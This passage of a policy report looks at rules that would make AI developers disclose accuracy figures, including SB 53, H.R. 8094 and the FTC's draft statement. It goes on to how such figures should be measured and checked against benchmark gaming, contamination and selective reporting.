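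Users at a hospital could open this information in the software, but HTI-1 did not make vendors publish it, so outside researchers would have needed a vendor or hospital to share the figures. The certification bodies, private organisations that the department authorises, check that the software can display the required information but do not repeat the vendor's tests.

In December 2025 the department proposed a successor, HTI-5, that would remove the 31 items, mainly to cut compliance costs and leave vendors freer to innovate. The proposal, whose full title includes "Deregulatory Actions to Unleash Prosperity", would also remove more than half of all the department's certification criteria. Public comments closed in February 2026, but only a final rule can release vendors from HTI-1.

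The department made this proposal less than a year after vendors had to start complying, which left very little time to learn whether the figures changed which tools hospitals bought or how doctors used them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models pass. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

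Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. The larger developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and publish a framework explaining how they manage such risk. Catastrophic risk means roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

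A developer could do all this without saying how often its model is wrong. For example, its report might list answering health questions as an intended use. Users would then know that the developer expects such questions, but not what share of the answers is correct.

According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 aims to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies get some power to verify what the companies say.

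SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so this kind of transparency is spreading faster than disclosure of ordinary quality. Congress could reverse that. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a draft in September 2026 that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

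### Bills in Congress

#### H.R. 8094

The federal proposal that covers quality most fully is H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it in the House on March 26, 2026. It would give the FTC a year to write disclosure rules for foundation models, and the rules would start to apply 90 days later.

A company would fall under the rules if it offers a foundation model that meets any one of four conditions:

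- It performs well, or someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that pose a significant risk to matters such as security, public health, civil rights or consumer protection.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users, including those who reach it through other companies' products.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
- Its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

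Fully open-source models would be exempt. A company that builds a covered model on another company's covered model would link to the original disclosures and report its own significant changes.

Most of the required information concerns matters such as training data, computing power, known limitations and incident procedures. Section 2(b)(7), which covers quality, requires companies to report how their models score on public or industry-standard benchmarks, whether in their own tests or in an audit. This includes reporting the precautions a model takes where the risk of inaccurate or harmful information is higher. The section lists twelve such subjects, including health, elections, education, law enforcement, hiring, and decisions on loans and housing. The list also includes biological and nuclear weapons, so the same clause covers both everyday mistakes and catastrophic misuse.

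The bill's wording leaves a good deal to the FTC. It does not specify which benchmarks count or who chooses them, and a company may run the tests itself. Nor is it clear whether companies would have to report accuracy on each of the twelve subjects or only describe their precautions. Suppose a developer publishes its model's score on a general-knowledge test and adds that the model advises people with medical questions to see a doctor. That would satisfy the looser reading even if half of the model's medical answers were wrong, while the stricter reading would also require results from a medical benchmark. The FTC could settle this by regulation, but a later commission could change the rules, and the bill requires the agency to review them every year.

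Requiring developers only to publish benchmark results would add little, because nearly all the large developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index already publish some. Section 2(b)(7) does not mention the information most of them omit, such as the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat the tests.

The bill's rules on format may be more useful. Each company would have to publish the information on its website in a form that consumers can read. Substantially similar information would appear in one place on the FTC's website in machine-readable form. Comparison services could then collect figures for every covered model without searching through dozens of long documents. Companies could redact material to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law, but the bill does not list trade secrets as a ground for redaction.

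Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports divided reactions to the bill. Beyer said he wanted the public to know how companies train and test their models, without companies giving away their "secret sauce". TechNet, a trade group, said its members support federal transparency rules. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, thought companies might distrust an agency that critics accuse of politicisation. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, saw the bill as mainly a source of new lawsuits. He is probably worried more about training data, over which AI companies already face many copyright suits, than about benchmark scores.

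The House sent the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 8094* (2026), showed no further action by June.

#### The senators' bill

Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, both Democrats, and Katie Britt and James Lankford, both Republicans, have a separate proposal, which Coons introduced on September 23, 2026. Targeted News Service calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act (ASTA). *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. These would cover user data, safety safeguards and risks, according to *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (Walter, 2026), which makes ASTA closer to SB 53 than to a rule about accuracy.

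In an earlier letter, the same four senators called model cards and system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models", according to the Office of Sen. Britt. Today's cards are harder to compare than food labels, because AI developers mostly choose their own tests, while American food law fixes which nutrients go on the label and in what units. The letter asked companies to keep monitoring their models' performance, but the disclosures it requested were of new developments relating to security and user safety, which need not include an error rate.

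Another House bill, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. All three bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC has proposed using its existing powers to police accuracy, though it uses the word in an unusual sense. In July 2026 it published a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* and asked for comments by the end of the month. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how the federal ban on deception applies when state laws lead developers to alter their models' answers. On August 31, the Federal Register still listed the statement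 as a proposal with no effective date.

Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems are meant to give accurate, objective and useful answers within the limits of the technology, and customers reasonably expect this. A company that deliberately steers its system towards another goal without telling customers may therefore be deceiving them. The FTC's examples include steering for ideological reasons, under political pressure or to avoid liability under a state law. The state law it mainly targets is Colorado's AI Act, which can make companies liable for discriminatory outcomes. The FTC (2026) argues that federal law overrides such a statute where the two conflict.

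A company can avoid the charge of misleading users by telling them about the other goal, provided the notice is prominent enough to change what they expect, which a sentence in the terms of service would not be.

Such a notice is very different from an accuracy figure. If a company adjusts a hiring assistant to recommend men and women at similar rates, the statement might require the company to tell employers about the adjustment, but the company would not have to say how often the assistant recommends unsuitable people. The FTC also treats hallucinations separately, because errors caused by technical limits generally do not raise the same concerns. A developer would therefore have no new duty to disclose that its model invents a third of its citations.

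#### Whether a whole model can be accurate

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. They object on free-speech grounds and also argue that the agency misunderstands accuracy. The term makes sense for a medical classifier, whose output can be compared with a known diagnosis, but a language model has no single correct output for most requests. Individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but the groups say that asking whether the whole model is accurate is like asking whether a search engine's algorithm is accurate.

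They also reject the idea that a developer could leave a model unaltered. After a model learns patterns from a large amount of text, its developer trains it further to answer questions and behave usefully, partly by collecting people's judgements about which answers are better. Every step involves choices, so there is no neutral version of the model to steer away from.

This is a strong objection to a government verdict on whether a whole model is accurate. It is much weaker against a rule that requires results on a fixed set of questions with known answers, because the groups themselves accept that individual facts can be accurate or inaccurate. The objection is still a reason for such a rule to present the result as a score on those questions rather than as the model's accuracy.

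#### Telling a mistake from a hidden goal

*Public Comment re* (Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, compares the statement with the cases the FTC cites to support it. Those cases involved specific, measurable deceptions, such as a health claim with no study behind it or a fee the company had promised not to charge. The FTC quotes much vaguer claims from AI companies. One calls xAI's chatbot Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion", a description that no test could confirm or refute. The companies also warn users about hallucinations.

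Inserra and colleagues then ask how the FTC could distinguish a mistake from a hidden agenda. A slanted answer might come from deliberate training, a pattern in the data or a hallucination, and a user who sees only the answer cannot tell which. The FTC could demand internal documents, but it would still have to decide how much slant is too much.

They also discuss Fable 5, a model that Anthropic re-released with stronger safeguards after the government had blocked its use on security grounds. Questions on certain subjects now go to less capable models, which give less complete or accurate answers. Inserra and colleagues argue that this would appear deceptive under the FTC's theory because it steers users away from what they asked for. A clear notice would presumably solve that legal problem, but users still would not know how much worse the substitute answers are, and a benchmark score for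 Fable 5 alone would overstate the quality of the answers they get on those subjects.

Cato would prefer the FTC to teach people how to evaluate what AI systems tell them. But its criticism of vague promises also gives regulators a reason to ask for numbers. An outside tester can check a published error rate, unlike a claim that a chatbot seeks the truth, if the developer also releases the questions and scoring method.

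## Choosing which figures to require

A developer can fully comply with a law that requires it to publish its system's accuracy and still mislead buyers, because even a useless product can get a high share of cases right. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide which errors to count, which tests to use, whose results to report separately and when developers must test again.

### Rare conditions

Suppose a program screens people for a disease and is right 95% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. A health service uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 2% are sick. The program flags 190 of the 200 sick people, but it also flags 5% of the 9,800 healthy people, or 490. Only 190 of its 680 alarms, about 28%, are right. A rival program that declares everyone healthy would be right for 98% of these people. If developers had to disclose only accuracy, the rival would rank first, although it never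 finds a sick person.

The share of people who have the condition is called the base rate. It strongly affects how far a doctor can trust an alarm from the first program:

| Base rate | Sick people flagged, per 10,000 screened | Healthy people flagged, per 10,000 screened | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
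| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

A developer that tested the program on equal numbers of sick and healthy people could truthfully publish the last figure, which would badly mislead a health service that screens the general public.

A rule can prevent this by requiring two figures instead of one: the share of sick people the program flags (its sensitivity) and the share of healthy people it clears (its specificity). Neither depends directly on the base rate, though both may change if a hospital's patients have milder disease than those in the test. A customer who knows roughly how common the disease is among its own patients can work out how likely a flagged or cleared patient is to be sick. Many customers won't do this calculation, so the rule could also make developers publish a table like this one. All the figures should come from the same alarm setting, because a more sensitive setting catches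 more sick people but raises more false alarms.

### Wrong answers and declined questions

A chatbot can decline to answer, so its accuracy alone does not show how often it is wrong. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, while another answers 50% correctly and has a rate of 4%. The hallucination rates are real results from autumn 2026, but the accuracies are assumed to keep the sums simple. Out of every 100 questions, the first model fails to answer 40 correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of those, or 23.6. The second fails to answer 50 correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of those, or 2.

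| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 60 | 23.6 | 16.4 | 72% |
| Second model | 50 | 2 | 48 | 96% |

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, the first model is worth 60 − 23.6*c* and the second 50 − 2*c*. The first is therefore better only when *c* is less than 10/21.6, or about 0.46, which means that a wrong answer does less than about 46% as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone trying to remember the name of a film, since a wrong title wastes only a moment, but it isn't true for a lawyer who might put an invented case in a court filing.

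Requiring only the hallucination rate would mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, found the lowest rate, 1%, in a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B on an earlier version of the benchmark that produced these rates.

The rate can also make a good model look bad. If a model answers 90 questions in 100 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2, its hallucination rate is 80%. Another model that answers 50 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 42 has a rate of 16%, though its users get wrong answers just as often. The simplest remedy is to require developers to report how many questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, from which anyone can calculate the other figures.

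### The AA-Omniscience results of autumn 2026

The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests factual knowledge in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* counts a partial answer as neither right nor wrong, like a refusal. It also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The firm revised the questions in October, so results from the old and new versions are not comparable.

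| Model and developer | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | First | 63% | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | First | 50% | 15% | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Revised | 48% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Revised | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Revised | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
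| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Revised | 68% | about 69% | 46 |

The results for the first version come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and most of those for the revised version from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The two figures marked "about" can be calculated from the other two figures in their rows.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score of these models, but it was not the best for everyone. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 answered about seven more correctly than Gemini and about 13 more wrongly. Opus would be better for users whose loss from a wrong answer is less than roughly half their gain from a right one.

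The 59% hallucination rate in the worked example is that of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that rate but no accuracy figure, only that the model's accuracy was second to that of Claude Fable 5.2. Its accuracy is therefore probably higher than the 60% assumed above. If it were 66%, the break-even point would move from 0.46 to about 1, meaning that the model would match Gemini 4 Argon for a user who loses about as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. A hallucination rate published without an accuracy figure is therefore of little use for choosing between models.

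These figures also don't show how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. The models have to answer without tools such as web search, and the October revision removed questions that had become too easy. Someone who asks a chatbot ordinary questions with web search on will presumably see fewer errors. A developer that has to publish such a result should also have to describe the test conditions.

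### One score or several

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tie at 46 on the revised test's net score. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and about 22 wrong, while Argon gets 48 right and 2 wrong. They tie because the net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one.

Another way of combining the same results puts Argon ahead. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Fable 5.1 gets 6.8 points for accuracy and about 1.6 for avoiding hallucinations, a total of 8.4. Argon gets 4.8 points for each, a total of 9.6. So Fable 5.1 is well ahead on accuracy, level with Argon on the net score and behind on this part of the index. All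 three rankings are valid, but each depends on a judgement about how much errors matter.

A single score can also hide a decline. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model from OpenAI, scored two points higher on the index than the version before it. But it scored 14 points lower on one test of coding agents that is not part of the index, because it more often left key facts out of its answers. A programmer who relied on the index might have upgraded to a model that was worse for their purposes.

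A single score is easier to use than several separate figures, and many people will look at nothing else. A regulator could allow developers to publish one if they also publish its parts and their weights. A comparison service for lawyers, for instance, could then recalculate the score with a heavier penalty for wrong answers.

### Whether a test predicts performance on the user's task

Artificial Analysis warns that its index may not apply directly to every use. Measurement researchers ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe a procedure for checking this, taken from Hanna Wallach and colleagues. The designer starts with a loose idea and defines it precisely for a particular purpose. For example, "good at answering health questions" might become "the share of common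 questions from patients that a model answers without an error a doctor would consider dangerous." After settling the definition, the designer writes the questions and scoring rules and checks them against it.

Many benchmarks skip these steps. Branford and Kraft cite a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition at all. Slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they claimed to measure. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which goes further than the review's findings justify. A benchmark with a vague definition might still rank models in the order that users would find helpful. To find out, researchers would have to compare benchmark scores with results in actual use, but the review looked at how people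 had designed the tests.

The best direct comparisons between developers' test results and independent ones come from specialised software. Several of Epic's hospital models, for instance, did worse in independent tests than in Epic's own, even though the tests used the same kind of measure. A general benchmark is therefore likely to be a worse guide to performance at any one hospital than Epic's own figures were.

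For general models, there is evidence that a higher overall score doesn't guarantee better results on work-like tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher on the Intelligence Index than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did worse on GDPval-AA, a set of tasks drawn from 44 occupations. GDPval-AA is itself a benchmark, so this result doesn't show which model office workers would find more useful. Before making any test compulsory, a regulator could give several models to people in the relevant job and check whether the models that score highest on the test also produce the best work.

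#### Who should run the task-specific tests

Task-specific tests can uncover problems that a general knowledge test would miss, because a model might know a great deal and still misreport an article it is given. For example, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of the cases it examined, according to the data site Voronoi.

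Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything people do with it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the companies supplying such models cannot foresee many of the models' uses, while the companies that build them into products are closer to the people affected. The paper is about fairness, but the same reasoning applies to accuracy. The developer of a general model could publish results on general tests, and a company that uses the model to screen job applicants could publish how well the finished product screens them.

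This leaves chatbots that developers sell directly to the public. A rule could require developers to publish test results for each use they advertise. A company that promotes its chatbot as a source of health information, for example, would have to publish results on health questions. Suitable tests exist for some subjects. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for grading the answers. A developer could avoid the duty by advertising fewer uses, so the rule might also have to cover common uses that developers don't advertise.

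### Results by group and language

An average can hide poor results for a minority of users. Suppose a speech-recognition program gets 95% of words right for nine tenths of its users and 65% for the rest. Its average is 92%, higher than a rival that gets 91% right for everyone. A court that needs accurate transcripts of every witness should probably prefer the rival, but the averages alone would favor the first program.

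Raman and colleagues cite research that found such gaps in real systems. Speech recognition made more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and programs that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, were more accurate on lighter skin, which was over-represented in their training data. A biased speech recognition transcript can become part of a court record and affect later decisions.

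A benchmark's questions can also be skewed toward certain people and places. Branford and Kraft describe a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had disproportionately many questions about men and Western places. A model could do well on such a test and still answer poorly when asked about the countries where many of its users live. The Intelligence Index is mainly in English, and Artificial Analysis tests other languages separately. A Polish speaker choosing a chatbot therefore needs a result in Polish.

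To report results by group, a developer needs to know which group each test case belongs to and have enough cases from each group. Collecting people's race or health data raises privacy concerns. A regulator could limit the requirement to differences that are likely to matter for the product, such as skin tone for melanoma software and accent for speech recognition, and set a minimum number of cases for each group.

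### Error margins

Every test uses a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have produced a different score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) in either direction. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, so a score of 60% has a margin of about 2 percentage points. The Intelligence Index also includes a physics test with only 40 questions, on which a score of 50% would have a margin of about 16 points.

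On a small test, the order of the models can be partly luck. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 59% and Gemini 4 Argon 57%, a difference of little more than one task. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which evens out variation between runs but does not change which tasks are in the test. Because both models are tested on the same tasks, the margin of error may be smaller for the difference between them than for each score, but a two-point lead on 66 tasks is still weak evidence that one model is better.

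Published margins of error make it easier to tell a real lead from a lucky one. In a benchmark of 3D scenes, people vote on which of two models did better, and the votes produce ratings like those used in chess. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives a range of 1,246 to 1,297 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 1,176 to 1,232 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came second. These ranges do not overlap, so Fable is very probably better. Claude Opus 5.5 was two points behind Sonnet, which is little evidence that Sonnet is better, because Sonnet's range is 56 points wide.

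Margins of error matter even more for results on smaller groups and for rare errors. If only 100 of the 1,000 people in a speech test belong to a minority, a score of 65% for that group has a margin of error of almost 10 points. A developer that finds no dangerous errors in 100 answers cannot claim that its model never makes them, since a model that made such an error 3% of the time would still pass that test about one time in 20. A rule should therefore require developers to disclose the number of test cases as well as the score.

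### Keeping the figures current

An annual report would be too slow for AI. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new edition of the Intelligence Index on October 27, Gemini 4 Carbon passed it the next day, and by November 17 two newer models were ahead of both. A buyer using a report from the summer would be reading about products that developers had already replaced.

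The duty to test should apply whenever a developer releases a new version or makes a change that could noticeably affect the results. Automated tests with fixed answers are fairly easy to repeat, but clinical studies are not. A developer of medical software might therefore have to rerun a standard set of cases after every update but repeat its clinical study only after a major change. Until it repeated the study, it would have to say which version the study covered.

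Tests also become outdated, because a question that nearly every model gets right no longer helps to distinguish between them. Test designers then replace it, which can change the scores even if the models stay the same. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped some tests, added others and changed the weights for the next edition, in which Astra scored 57 and Argon 50. Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% when the firm revised AA-Omniscience, so someone comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that Google had fixed most of the problem.

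Each published figure should include the date of the test and the versions of the model and the benchmark. When a regulator replaces a test, it could have developers run both the old and new ones for a while, as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods behind a price index. People could then tell whether scores changed because the models changed or because the questions did. A law that named particular benchmarks would be hard to keep up to date, so it would be better to let an agency maintain the list.

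### A standard set of tests or the developer's choice

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra shows what can happen when developers choose their own tests. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but within a week Artificial Analysis found a rate of 51%. Artificial Analysis calculates its rate as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, but even as a share of all questions, its result is about 19%. The two companies used different questions, and nobody outside OpenAI can fully explain the gap. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said OpenAI's technical document gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

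OpenAI's figure was still of some use. The company reported 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found 92%, so both agreed that the newer model hallucinated much less. A developer's own test can show progress from one of its models to the next, but customers will learn very little from comparing its results with those of a rival's different test.

Even a shared benchmark is not enough if developers choose how to run it. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the benchmark's standard ones. OpenAI also raised its published cybersecurity score for GPT-5.6 Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said the higher score came from a setting customers could not buy and that it was considering going back to the lower score. OpenAI disclosed in its launch post that the scores were the highest at any level of effort. A standard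 rule could require results for the default version that most customers get and allow developers to add their best result next to them.

Developers have a reasonable case for choosing the tests themselves. They know what their products are for, and users would learn little about a program that writes code from a compulsory test of general knowledge. Developers can adopt a better test as soon as someone invents it, while an agency might take years. A bad official test could also do more damage than a bad voluntary one. Branford and Kraft argue that once a benchmark becomes a standard, it influences what researchers build, and they point out that elite Western institutions created most of the popular ones. Developers would also have a stronger reason to train their models for a test that every customer sees.

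These arguments are strongest for general-purpose models, whose users want very different things, and weakest for products that all do the same job. Every veterinary clinic that buys X-ray software, for example, wants to know how many tumours it misses and how many healthy animals it flags. A regulator could require all developers of this software to test it on the same set of images, which no developer had seen before, and to report the results by species and breed size.

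For general models, a short compulsory list would be safer than a long one. It could cover how often a model, at its default settings, answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines to answer on a few common subjects and in the main languages of the market. Developers could choose further tests but would have to report them in a standard format, with the number of questions, the error margin, the date and the settings. They should also have to name these tests in advance, because developers who choose after seeing the results will tend to publish the flattering ones.

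## Checking that the published figures are true

A developer can mislead buyers with a carefully measured, accurately reported figure. It may have tested many versions and published only the best score, left out tests on which the system did badly, trained the system on the test questions, or tested a version that customers can't buy. A rule that only forbids false figures would not cover any of these practices. It also would not cover companies that publish nothing, and the record of similar laws suggests there will be many such companies.

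### The best of many versions

Before a launch, a developer usually has several versions of a model, each trained slightly differently. It can test them all and release the one that scores highest. This is a sensible way to choose a product, but the winning score will probably be too high, because every test result involves some luck and the winner is likely to have had more of it than the others.

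Suppose that all the versions are equally good and that luck typically moves each score up or down by about 10 points (a standard error of 10, with normally distributed errors). The more versions the developer tests, the more the best score overstates the model's quality:

| Versions tested | Average overstatement, in points |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce chess-style ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests and found that some developers could test unreleased versions of their models privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.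 Google had 10 such versions on the site between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

To measure the advantage, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, which few users would notice. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

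Arena, the company that runs the site, disputes much of this. It points out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlap, and says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer. It calculates that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points to a rating after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

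Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena has a reputation to protect. Arena's estimate of the effect is probably better. The researchers' simulated gain depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary. Their paper puts it at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's argument about margins of error is weaker, because a developer that picks the highest of many scores is taking advantage of those margins.

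Arena's reply also suggests a remedy. Votes cast after the developer has chosen a version give a fair rating because they couldn't have influenced the choice. Arena promised to mark ratings as provisional until a model has 2,000 new votes, though only when more than 10 versions were in testing at once. A disclosure rule could apply the same idea to any benchmark. Developers could choose a version however they like, but the published score would have to come from questions that weren't used to choose it. Singh and colleagues would go further by making every score permanently public and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

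### Leaving out the bad results

Selective reporting can also mislead when none of the results are due to luck. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each beats the other on 10 of 20 benchmarks. If each developer publishes only the 10 it wins, each can show its own model in first place on every published benchmark. An auditor who repeated the published tests would confirm every number. Outsiders need a list of all the tests the developer ran to notice the omission.

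A developer can even present scores from different models as if they came from one. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score might be real, but no customer could get a model that achieves all of them.

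### Testing one version and releasing another

Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick also shows that a truthful footnote may help little. The announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, gave a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The ranking exaggerates the difference somewhat, because many models had nearly equal ratings.

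The site's operators said in a statement (quoted in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters, and they changed their rules. But a reader who noticed the word "experimental" would still not have known how well the ordinary version performed. The simplest safeguard is for the tester to get the product as a customer would, by downloading it or opening an ordinary account, and to record exactly which version it received.

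### Questions the model has already seen

A model that has seen a test's questions and answers during training may remember the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. If a model can answer half of the questions unaided but has memorised a fifth of the test, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. It will rank above a model that can answer 55% unaided and has memorised nothing.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows why buyers need to know who controls a test. OpenAI used it to promote its o3 model in December 2024. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create the problems, and that both companies had agreed to keep this secret until the launch. OpenAI had also promised not to train the model on the problems, but only verbally. Branford and Kraft argue that such a deal invalidates the whole idea of evaluation. They cite no evidence that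 OpenAI broke its promise, so the score may have been sound, but nobody outside the two companies could check.

Developers can also train on material that closely resembles the test. Branford and Kraft mention suspicions that some do this for SWE-Bench, a programming test. Singh and colleagues measured the effect by training models on data from Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of this data from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena objects that the result is weak evidence about ratings from live voting, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The objection is fair, but a compulsory government test might well have fixed questions too.

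Contamination is hard to prove after a model has been trained. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that searching the training data for the exact wording of test questions will miss paraphrases and translations. Getting the model to recite a question isn't proof either, because models can sometimes complete a passage word for word without having seen it in training. Test designers can hide unique markers, known as canaries, in their questions and later check whether a model has learned them, but a developer may be able to remove the markers before training.

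A more reliable safeguard would be for an independent body to write new questions for each round of testing and keep them from developers until the round is over. When the test runs on a developer's own computers, the body would also have to stop the developer from saving the questions.

### What companies do when nobody checks

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring and promotion to get an independent bias audit of the tools every year, publish it, and tell candidates about the tools, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audits cover bias, not accuracy in general, but the city has to find employers that don't publish them, as the enforcer of an accuracy disclosure rule would.

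The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. State auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's reviews of companies and its handling of complaints.

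The city had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprints. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law or may not use such a tool, and its website looks the same either way. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. A duty on developers would be easier to enforce, because a regulator can see which products are on sale and check whether each has a published figure.

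Even public bodies neglect such duties. Australia requires most central government agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 173 agencies in November 2025, more than a year after the government first issued the policy. They found statements from 101. All of these discussed compliance with regulations, but only 41% defined AI.

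#### Compliance with California's AB 2013

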